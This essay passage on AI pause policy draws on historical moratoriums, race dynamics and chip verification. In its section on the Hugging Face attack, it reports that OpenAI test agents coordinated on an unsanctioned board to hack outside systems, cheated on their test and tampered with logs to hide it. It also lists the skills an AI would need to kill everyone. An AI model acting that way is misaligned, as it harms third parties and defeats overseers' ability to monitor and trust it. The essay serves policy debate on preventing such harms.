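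The usual version of the dilemma assumes that waiting brings knowledge. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) lists this among the dilemma's assumptions and questions whether it still holds. If Hobbhahn is right, a government that waits may lose control without gaining much understanding.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could easily reverse or correct if they proved wrong, because he didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem. By that rule, a government should lean towards stopping early, since it can lift a halt but can't recall a stolen model. He also thought competition, large scale and long lead times make a mature technology hard to change, and frontier AI already has all three.

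### Why no alarm may sound

When a fire alarm rings, people rarely debate whether to leave the building. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that there will be no equivalent signal for AI.

He started from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students fill out a questionnaire in a room and let smoke in. A student alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it 10% of the time. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even after the smoke made them cough. If each student in a group had acted as they would have alone, about 98% of the groups would have reported it.

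Yudkowsky thinks the students stayed in the room more because they feared looking foolish than because they doubted there was a fire. A ringing alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, because most alarms are false. But everybody hears the alarm and knows that everybody else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. AI has no such signal, so researchers who see a surprising result look at their colleagues and find them calmly carrying on with their work, as the students did.

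He also doesn't expect experts to supply the signal. Important inventions often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to some of the people who are about to make them. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. A reader in a MetaFilter discussion of the essay objected that AI had the opposite record, because it had been ten years away for longer than he had been alive. This is a fair complaint about the choice of examples, since looking only at inventions that arrived turns up forecasts that put the date too late and misses forecasts of things that never came.

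The objection doesn't refute the argument about embarrassment, and a trigger written into law may be the best way to deal with that problem. If governments agree in advance that a certain reading means "stop and decide", an official who acts on it doesn't have to convince anyone that she isn't panicking. Like a fire alarm, the trigger can help in this way without being very accurate, but it has to be hard to argue with. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress didn't meet that requirement. METR's estimate of 1.9, against a limit of 2, left everyone free to keep waiting.

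Yudkowsky also probably overstated his case. Alexander recalls that until about 2023, people who worked on AI safety had little hope of a worldwide pause and planned for a race. Many of them changed their strategy after ChatGPT drew the general public's attention to AI. Its release convinced many people that worrying about AI was respectable, but it didn't settle when development should stop.

### Acting before the experts agree

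Geoffrey Irving doubts that the experts will settle their differences in time. He is a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and earlier worked on AI at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome and that the time to pause is now.

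The 50% expresses his view that several fundamental debates about AI will stay open until it is too late to change course, though he doesn't claim the figure is precise. In his account, an AI system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people to act for it, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. Companies deliberately train for very similar abilities. He asks people not to let urgent discussions get stuck in the harder disputes.

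Not knowing the answer to a question doesn't make the odds even. Someone who knows nothing about asteroids shouldn't give a 50% chance of an impact next year. But Irving's argument would still hold at a much lower probability, because it rests mainly on timing. If proof can only come after the danger has passed or killed everyone, a government that waits for proof has chosen to continue.

The harder problem for Irving is how to end his pause. If researchers can't settle these debates before someone builds superintelligence, a pause might never produce the agreement that would justify lifting it. Irving must believe either that a pause would let researchers answer more of the questions, or that governments can let development resume without all the answers. Both are reasonable, but the second means later accepting some of the uncertainty he finds unacceptable today.

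In the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving said governments should intervene now, or preferably should have done so already. Some of his recommendations don't have to wait for a treaty. A country can invest by itself in defences against biological attacks, cyberattacks and manipulation. Companies could pause briefly around particularly dangerous training runs and move resources to safety. Longer, internationally coordinated slowdowns are the hardest option and take the longest to prepare.

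### Counting back from the threshold

An example with invented figures shows why preparation time matters. Suppose an international agreement and its checks take 24 months to set up. If that work starts only when a trigger fires six months before the threshold, the halt will take effect 18 months after developers cross it, however accurate the trigger is. If there is an even chance that developers will cross the threshold within 24 months, a government that starts today has an even chance of being too late, even if it makes no mistakes.

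Waiting makes this worse. If we also assume that the chance of crossing the threshold is the same every month, the chance that developers still haven't crossed it after *t* months is 2^(−*t*/24). The halt is ready in time if they haven't crossed it when preparations end.

| Preparations start | Ready in time if they take 24 months | If they take 12 months | If they take 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
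| Today | 50% | 71% | 84% |
| In 6 months | 42% | 59% | 71% |
| In 12 months | 35% | 50% | 59% |
| In 24 months | 25% | 35% | 42% |

Cutting a year from the preparations helps exactly as much as starting them a year earlier. This is a reason to do the slow work before anyone has decided on a halt. If governments had already located the chips, trained the inspectors and drafted the agreement, perhaps only six months of work would remain, and the six-month trigger would be just early enough.

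Nobody knows how long preparation would take. Irving thinks fewer than ten chief executives and political leaders might be able to slow frontier development substantially, and a group that small can reach an agreement in a week. But each would want to know that the others were keeping it, and the inspections would take far longer to arrange.

A law could take longer still, and given Congress's record, 24 months may be optimistic. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended that the United States spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and safeguards for it. Congress has since done little about the recommendation, and a children's online safety bill that both parties support has stalled repeatedly, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

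Pacing could provide some of the missing time by delaying the threshold, but the measures proposed so far would delay it very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled a rule that made companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in AI research. Even on generous assumptions, the rule delayed a Superhuman AI Researcher by a median of about two months. In the example above, two extra months would raise the chance of being ready from 50% to 53%.

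In the same modelling, a 14-day wait caused a delay of about two weeks if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run caused an estimated delay of two or three days, because its other research continued, though Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly low. He supports the waiting period but wants a longer one.

### Which mistake costs more

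Stopping too early would delay medical and economic gains. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and a halt would put other families in the same position. Irving worries less about the economic loss, because people are still far from making full use of existing models and could keep adopting them during a pause. But wider adoption would help businesses that want better software more than patients who need a discovery nobody has made yet.

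Grace thinks regulating AI too little is so much worse than regulating it too much that people shouldn't worry about getting the rules exactly right. To put her argument formally, let *p* be the chance that continuing leads to disaster, *E* the loss from an unnecessary halt, and *L* the extra loss from failing to halt when it was necessary. A halt is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *E*. If *L* is 50 times as large as *E*, that holds whenever *p* is above about 2%. Irving, who puts *p* at 50%, and a sceptic who puts it at 5% should then both choose to halt.

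wolajacy replies that a pause might mean nobody ever builds superintelligence, which he considers worse than running a moderate risk of extinction. In the formula, this makes *E* enormous too. But *E* is that large only if the halt becomes permanent, and Grace thinks people will restart something so valuable. She adds that people who fear a permanent halt seem to trust their present selves far more than their future ones, and will pay a huge price to keep the decision in their own hands.

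A better reply is that an early halt could rule out a later one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance the danger arrives within a year and an 80% chance it arrives in about five years. Suppose also that the public will accept one two-year halt but will refuse another if nothing seems to have justified the first. Halting today then prevents the disaster in 20% of cases, and waiting prevents it in 80%. Halting too early and halting too late now lead to the same irreversible harm, so the difference in harm that Grace relies on no longer favours halting at once.

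The strength of this argument depends on whether governments get only one attempt. The 2023 letter may have been premature, but people still took later calls for a slowdown seriously. However, the letter was only a request. People would be much less likely to believe a government again if it had closed laboratories and put people out of work over a danger that didn't appear.

Stopping early could also mean losing influence. Alexander objects to a strategy he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), under which careful companies must stop and their worried employees must resign, whatever anyone else does. He thinks they would give up whatever influence they would have at the last moment and get very little in return. His objection counts against stopping alone, but much less against an early pause that everyone joins, which he would prefer.

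Supporters of an early halt can limit the damage if it comes too early by saying at the start what would end it. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. If such a pause came too early, some months of progress would be lost. But it would probably hurt its supporters' credibility less than a halt presented as the last chance to save humanity, because they would have announced in advance that it might not last.

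### What followed the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident tests whether warnings lead to decisions. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of about 10,000 AI agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, according to testimony by METR's president, Chris Painter. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and was coordinated on a board OpenAI had not sanctioned. The agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs.

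Hacking, concealment and coordination are close to three of the four skills on Irving's list. The agents used these skills even though nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. They caused little economic damage and hurt no one, so the incident was about as good a warning as anyone could hope for. Hobbhahn told the senators, "These are our warning shots." OpenAI also called the incident a warning about the risks of more capable AI.

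Amodei changed his position most clearly. In June he had not wanted to propose tougher rules before the evidence supported them. In September he called for slowing the growth of capabilities, citing both the attack and the recent acceleration, so it is unclear whether the attack alone would have changed his mind. He disclosed that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and wrote that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it. Anthropic had already asked for a worldwide pausing mechanism in June, before the attack.

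Politicians reacted more slowly. Two days after the disclosure, the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI on 10 September, seven weeks after the disclosure, and called its leadership decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). The same day Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. The senators may have been responding partly to Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who had resigned two days earlier and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly.

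In *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, the essayist Rebecca Solnit (2026) wrote of Coxon's resignation, "This is the week that someone pulled the fire alarm on AI." She also noted that some people took the resignation for a publicity stunt. The fire alarm in Yudkowsky's analogy works because no one in the building wonders whether the others will think it is a trick. People who distrust the AI industry are likely to distrust a warning from inside it, yet insiders are the first to see the evidence.

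The alarm had settled little by the time of the Senate hearing on 30 September. Sam Altman declined an invitation to testify. The senators had all heard the same account of the attack, but it had not changed what they thought about China. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down might give China an advantage. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, was sure that China wouldn't pause if the United States did. Gallego found it implausible that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

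A warning could trigger a worldwide halt only if China's leaders heeded it too. In a small sign that they might, President Xi Jinping warned in a speech against a "loss of control" over AI, which some listeners took as a fear that humanity would lose control of the technology, according to The New York Times' *When AI goes rogue* (2026).

By early December, companies had let evaluators in or promised to, and six had signed an accord that did not limit the pace of AI development. Anthropic had delayed a training run but denied that any incident had prompted the delay. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, had sued OpenAI, but asked the court only to keep the company and its agents out of other people's computers. Congress had passed no law, and no government had ordered a halt.

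The warning therefore changed what people in power were willing to discuss, but after more than four months it had produced no decision about whether development should continue. In the lead-time example, that delay would have used up most of a six-month warning before the two years of preparation had begun.

One case can't show that warnings always fail, and a more damaging attack would surely get a stronger response. But Amodei fears that a similar swarm with greater abilities could do catastrophic damage within a year. People can easily dismiss a warning that is mild enough to survive, and it may be too late to act by the time one persuades everybody. Officials may not even hear of the next mild incident. At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that companies might never report many of these incidents publicly.

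### The dates people have named

In December 2025 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told The Guardian that humanity would have to decide, probably between 2027 and 2030, whether to take the "ultimate risk" of letting AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. He thought this could bring great benefits or be the moment when people lost control.

A year later, the early end of his range looks more likely than the late end. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies slow down, and Hobbhahn told the Senate that frontier laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. OpenAI's own target is March 2028.

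Others see more time. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) finds that, for at least the next three years, AI has no realistic way to kill everyone. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the company.

The last column of the table shows when a government would have to begin if preparations really took 24 months.

| Source and date | Event | When | Latest start |
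|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A Superhuman AI Researcher, without a slowdown | 2027 | 2025 |
| Kaplan, December 2025 | The choice about AI that trains itself | 2027–2030 | 2025–2028 |
| Hobbhahn, September 2026 | Fully automated AI researchers become possible | By September 2028 | September 2026 |
| Irving, October 2026 | People's actions have determined the outcome | October 2028–October 2036 | October 2026–October 2034 |
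| Decker, November 2026 | A realistic route to extinction, at the earliest | November 2029 | November 2027 |

These forecasts concern different events, so Decker and Lifland could both be right. Companies might automate their research in 2027 and still be years from building a system that could kill everyone. But a government that waited for Decker's date would be deciding long after companies had automated their research, when stopping would probably be harder. Even on Decker's forecast, the government has less than a year to begin.

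Kaplan's date may also be misleading because AI is unlikely to start training itself on a particular day. In his November essay, Amodei described recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, on which somebody has to set a threshold. Kaplan had spoken of a choice for humanity, but Anthropic set a first threshold for itself that month, when it adopted the 14-day wait, and it can change that threshold without anyone else's approval.

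## What past moratoriums show

In 1974 a group of American biologists halted some of their own experiments, although no accident had prompted them to. Scientists and governments have also tried to stop other technologies at a threshold, and the results give some idea of how a halt to AI development might go.

Four cases are useful here. Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos in ways that the resulting children can pass on. Mirror life would consist of organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known living things, and nobody has made any. The nuclear test moratorium was an informal agreement between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons.

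| | Recombinant DNA | Heritable genome editing | Mirror life | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who called for the stop? | Eleven American scientists, including inventors of the method | The organisers of a scientific summit in 2015 | Dozens of scientists in 2024, some of whom had worked towards it | The Soviet government, then all three nuclear powers |
| What was the threshold? | Two types of experiment | A pregnancy with an edited embryo | An organism that can reproduce | Any nuclear explosion |
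| How near was the capability? | Laboratories were already planning the work | Within three years | At least ten years away | The three countries already had the weapons |
| Did anyone consult the public? | Not until the stop was over | The organisers asked for it, but no lasting forum followed | Mostly experts so far | No, though testing became an election issue |
| How long did the stop hold? | Seven months | Three years until the first known births | Since December 2024 | Almost three years |
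| What ended it? | A vote by scientists, who set safety rules | One researcher broke it, but no country has explicitly legalised the practice | Nothing yet | The Soviet Union resumed testing |

### The biologists who stopped themselves

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The biologist Robert Pollack phoned to warn him against putting the virus's genes into bacteria that live in the human gut. Berg postponed that part of the work (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). By 1974 other researchers had found a much easier way to join DNA, and several laboratories were planning to use it.

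In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They admitted that their concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed an easier method of recombining DNA, both signed, so the pause also limited the work of people who supported it.

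Everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. A group called Science for the People sent an open letter asking them to extend the moratorium until the public could take part, but the conference never formally discussed the request. On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists that they might be liable for accidents and that government officials might end up writing their rules. Fredrickson, who later oversaw those rules as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), thinks this made the scientists more determined to agree among themselves.

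The next morning they voted overwhelmingly for the statement "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Four or five people opposed the full set of conclusions, including Cohen, who objected that he hadn't seen the final wording, and James Watson, who had signed the original call and now wanted fewer restrictions.

The biologists needed experiments to find out whether the experiments were dangerous, the same problem that Dean Ball raised about superintelligence. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended matching precautions to the estimated risk, starting with strict rules and loosening them as knowledge improved. Riskier work needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to live outside them. The NIH guidelines of 1976 required some strains to be so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would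 survive an escape. Scientists continued to defer a few experiments that no available laboratory could contain.

The NIH funded most of this research and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the rules. It relaxed the rules substantially from the end of 1978, after experience had shown that the dangers were slight. Scientists can learn from experience in this way only if their containment works, and OpenAI's containment failed in July 2026.

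The public argument over recombinant DNA research began after Asilomar and lasted about five years, with angry town meetings, lawsuits and draft laws. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on the research at Harvard and MIT and suspended some of it. A panel of residents then studied the subject for months and recommended letting the work continue with extra safeguards. This is an encouraging precedent for a citizens' assembly on AI because ordinary people came to understand a technical dispute and reached a moderate verdict. But they had months to do so only because the city had suspended the disputed work.

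Historians have become wary of treating Asilomar as a model. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's legacy is scientists governing themselves, more than any particular set of rules. *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the version people now invoke "Asilomar-in-memory", describes it as a myth, and argues for more democratic deliberation about gene editing instead.

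### The same two conditions, ten years earlier

The conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence closely resemble those in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), issued by the organisers of an international summit in Washington. They wrote that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients "unless and until" researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour of a particular use. David Baltimore, who chaired the organising committee, and Berg, who was a member, had both helped to write the 1974 letter.

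Laboratories could still edit embryos for research, as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy. The threshold was clear, but researchers could keep improving the method without crossing it. The committee asked the academies to create a permanent international forum. Eric Lander, another member, and others later complained, in a text reposted by Desdemona Despair, that nobody had set up a mechanism for this kind of dialogue. As a result, no one could judge whether society had reached a consensus.

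In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited, supposedly to protect them from HIV. A third such child was born later. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally, according to Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). Some scientists had been in contact with him, though *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* notes that it is still unclear how much they supported him.

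The organisers of a second summit, meeting in Hong Kong that same week, condemned the experiment. But the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) also said it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. Its criteria for allowing heritable editing included a compelling medical need and independent oversight, but "attention to societal effects" had replaced the earlier requirement for broad societal consensus. According to *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, the German Ethics Council described the change as a move from forbidding the practice while the risks were unknown to permitting it once they were known.

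If the Statement on Superintelligence has a similar history, its demand for public consent may be dropped first, because scientists can report progress on safety but nobody has the job of reporting progress toward public consent.

Several pioneers of gene editing, including Lander, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, tried to fix this in March 2019 by calling for a global moratorium of perhaps five years. The NIH backed the call, MIT Technology Review reported. After the moratorium, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, justified the use and built broad consensus at home, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later*. Governments never adopted the plan.

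No country has a law that explicitly permits heritable genome editing, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). One reason is that the method still isn't ready. Researchers can't confirm, without destroying an embryo, that they have edited every relevant cell. Demand is also small, because most couples at risk of passing on a serious disorder can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one.

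The technical obstacle to heritable editing may be shrinking. *Scientists edited DNA in human embryos* (Gefen, 2026) reports that in June 2026, researchers at Columbia University used a gentler method to alter single letters of DNA in human embryos, with no intention of starting a pregnancy. South Africa's ethics council withdrew its guidance on heritable editing in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected, and a national dialogue began in October 2026. The dialogue reached no decision, but it began before anyone there had used the technique.

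### Stopping before anyone can start

Mirror bacteria might spread unchecked because immune systems and predators evolved to deal with ordinary molecules. In December 2024, dozens of scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections" in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

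Some of the scientists who oppose making mirror life once worked towards it. These opponents don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Making them was at least a decade away in 2025, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will mirror reagents or products be added to the Australia Group* (2025).

ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization accepts research on mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs, but wants a red line at organisms that reproduce. It also reports that a UNESCO committee has recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have refused to pay for attempts to make mirror organisms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025)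 recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for laws.

This is the earliest of the four stops, and so far the most successful. But it has hardly been tested, because nobody can make mirror life yet. The research it permits is bringing that closer. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, since laboratories had already built several of the parts, BBC Science Focus reported.

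### Almost three years without a test

At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, which put great political pressure on the American government, according to the National Security Archive. Before deciding how to respond, President Eisenhower and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan agreed with Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to hold a conference of scientists on how to detect secret tests. By November all three countries had stopped testing, and their diplomats were negotiating a treaty in Geneva.

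Western governments and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspections for a nuclear test ban. Western governments wanted to send inspectors to check for underground explosions. The Soviet government feared that the inspectors would discover how much it had exaggerated its stock of deliverable weapons, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

Some American officials also wanted to resume nuclear testing. In 1959 Eisenhower extended the American suspension by two months, overruling the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which complained that the suspension was delaying work on compact weapons, Time reported. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

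On 31 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb the next day, so it must have prepared while it was keeping the moratorium. Within two months it had tested the most powerful bomb ever made, at about 50 megatons. Khrushchev said he had resumed testing "with an aching heart" because the West was threatening war, according to Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*. The United States began its own series two weeks after the first Soviet test.

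CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) classes the nuclear testing moratorium as a partial success that then failed. The Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* describes how the tests that followed spread fallout, and how public alarm helped push governments into the treaty of 1963. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been unable to agree on how to inspect underground tests.

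### Did people stop in time, or only when it was easy?

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty to ban superintelligence, cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions on research when they aren't sure they can contain a new threat. The other cases give this view some support. Biologists abandoned mirror life, although some had built research programmes around it, and two hostile superpowers stopped nuclear testing for almost three years without a treaty or inspectors.

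Sceptics can reply that each moratorium held only while those observing it had little to lose. Few people could do recombinant DNA work in 1974, most of them depended on one funder, and there was no industry yet. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, a year after the pause ended. Hardly anybody needs heritable editing, and nobody can make a mirror bacterium. The nuclear powers already had their weapons, and their moratorium on testing ended when one of them saw more advantage in resuming tests. In a study of Asilomar as a precedent for AI, Grace listed the size of the field, commercial involvement and the risk of legal liability among the circumstances worth examining.

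The sceptics better explain how long the moratoriums lasted, but they don't explain why people stopped at all, often against their own interests and on thin evidence. The recombinant DNA pause was brief partly because its purpose was modest and the scientists achieved it. Four cases can't settle the matter, especially since they leave out technologies that people built without any serious attempt at restraint.

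The cases also set a low standard for success. One man broke the norm on genome editing after three years, but most people would still say the norm has worked fairly well, because the harm was limited to a few families. If a single superintelligence could escape human control, a halt that one developer broke after three years would have failed completely.

### What frontier AI has in common with them

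As in 1974, many of the people raising the alarm about AI are the ones building it, and they are warning mainly about harm that hasn't happened yet. A few companies employ most of the relevant experts. But no single public funder can discipline these companies, and their investors expect them to continue. Berg doubted in 2008 that a meeting like Asilomar could work again, according to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*.

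AI also involves far more money than mirror life research. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants related to mirror life, worth nearly $4 million in total, according to Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*. Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least 250 times as much in evaluating AI models alone. The mirror life scientists had the advantage of acting before anyone had customers or shareholders to disappoint. Even if an AI pause in 2023 would have come too early to teach people much, as Amodei believes, it would have been much easier to impose than one today.

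A limit on frontier AI would have the same main weakness as the genome editing norm, because permitted work keeps bringing the prohibited step closer. The threshold is also less clear, since AI companies can argue over whether they have crossed their own thresholds, while a doctor either transfers an edited embryo or doesn't. But a developer currently needs thousands of chips to train a frontier model, and governments can control those chips. He Jiankui needed only a small team.

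The nuclear moratorium is the closest match to an AI pause in the respects that worry governments most. Rival states see a military advantage in the technology, and each fears that the other will cheat or prepare to restart. An AI developer could likewise stop large training runs while it collected chips and improved its methods, then resume ahead of everyone else. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also warns, based on the nuclear period, that rivals are unlikely to think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. Verification would be harder for AI. Other countries could detect the explosion from an atmospheric test and measure the fallout, but a training run inside a data centre gives off no such signal, so governments would need other evidence that a rival had stopped.

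## Whether rival companies and countries would stop

American AI companies compete with one another for customers, investors and researchers, while the United States competes with China for economic and military power. People use each race as an excuse for not slowing the other. Executives say that their company can't stop alone and ask the government to slow everyone down. President Trump refuses because he thinks China would catch up. In September he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* (an article with the same title as the employees' letter). Chinese officials can then point to an American government that doesn't intend to slow down.

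Trump's excuse is weaker against a short slowdown than a long one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, the American companies could probably slow down together for a few months and stay ahead. But Chinese developers can rent chips abroad, copy published methods and perhaps steal models, so the lead in AI may be much shorter than the lead in chips.

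### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

Landemore and Tang, who want a global citizens' assembly to set the pace of AI, compare the problem to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts. Either can leave to catch a hare, but the other then gets nothing. Both prefer the stag, but each stays only if he trusts the other to stay.

With invented numbers, the payoffs for one of two rival companies might look like this. The other company faces the same choice.

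| | Its rival paces | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It paces | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

If the rival paces with probability *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is better when *p* is above two-thirds. A company that sees only a 60% chance of its rival pacing will race, even though both would be better off if they both paced.

If racing alone pays 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner takes the whole market, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is now worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every possible *p*. Each company races even if it is certain the other will pace, so both end up with 2 instead of 4.

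Trust is harder to achieve among more companies. Five of the companies that signed the White House accord develop frontier models, so each has four rivals. If one rival racing is enough to spoil the result and the rivals decide independently, then even in the stag hunt a company would have to be about 90% sure that each rival would not race.

Whether this is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on what a company or country would gain by racing alone, and that depends largely on whether it could control what it built. If a superintelligence would take power from its makers, as Aguirre argues, the payoff from racing alone might be negative. It could be far more than 5 if the system would obey them. The July escape of OpenAI's agents is therefore some evidence that the game is a stag hunt. Progress in safety research could turn it into a prisoner's dilemma by making it more attractive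 to race alone.

The money at stake is evidence that rival companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. However, Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks without waiting for its rivals to do the same. A company may therefore be able to pause briefly on its own without losing much, though a six-week delay is almost no evidence about the effects of a year-long one.

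A company's public promise to slow down if its rivals do is weak evidence that it would. A company in a prisoner's dilemma also gains when its rivals slow down, so it has a reason to make this promise even if it doesn't intend to keep it. Stronger evidence would be a company continuing to hold back after confirming that its rivals were doing the same, but companies can't yet confirm this.

Rivals may also disagree about what they stand to gain from racing. If Trump believes the winner takes everything, Xi should expect the United States to race, and should race too, even if he privately thinks both countries would do better to stop.

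### How inspections change the choice

Inspections can make pacing worthwhile in either game. Suppose each side has a chance *d* of discovering in time that the other is racing, and then races too, so that both get 2. In the stag hunt, pacing is then better than racing when *p* is above (2 − 2*d*) ÷ (3 − *d*). If a side that races alone gets 5, pacing is better when *p* is above (2 − 2*d*) ÷ (1 + *d*).

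| Chance of discovering a racing rival in time | Trust needed if racing alone pays 3 | Trust needed if racing alone pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | No amount is enough |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 18% | 22% |
| 90% | 10% | 11% |

If cheating has an even chance of being discovered, companies in the prisoner's dilemma need only as much trust as companies in the original stag hunt. If the chance is 90%, it hardly matters which of the two games they are in. Governments that can't agree on what winning would be worth could still agree to pace AI development if they had good inspections.

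Inspectors have to notice a violation in time to protect the side that kept the agreement. If two developers are three months apart and inspectors take four months to notice one, the discovery comes too late.

### What inspectors would have to show

Verification would have to show that a rival's known data centres were keeping to the limit, that it had no secret ones, and that its models were not improving in some other way.

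Inspectors would start by counting chips, which they would have to do very accurately. If China hypothetically had the equivalent of a million H100 chips and American analysts could count them to within 5%, they could miss 50,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about eight months. If they could count to within 1%, they could miss 10,000 chips, which would take more than three years to complete the same run. Better training methods would shorten both times.

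American export controls probably slow Chinese developers, but they may also be making this count harder. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy, and they need a licence to buy it. Bessent said that these companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own chips, according to AsiaOne. Chips made in China don't appear in American sales records. A count of the chips inside China also misses those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals on 16 November.

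A large data centre is difficult to hide because it needs so much electricity. With their servers and cooling, 10,000 H100 chips use about 14 megawatts, enough for more than 10,000 American homes. A government could still hide them in a factory that already used far more power.

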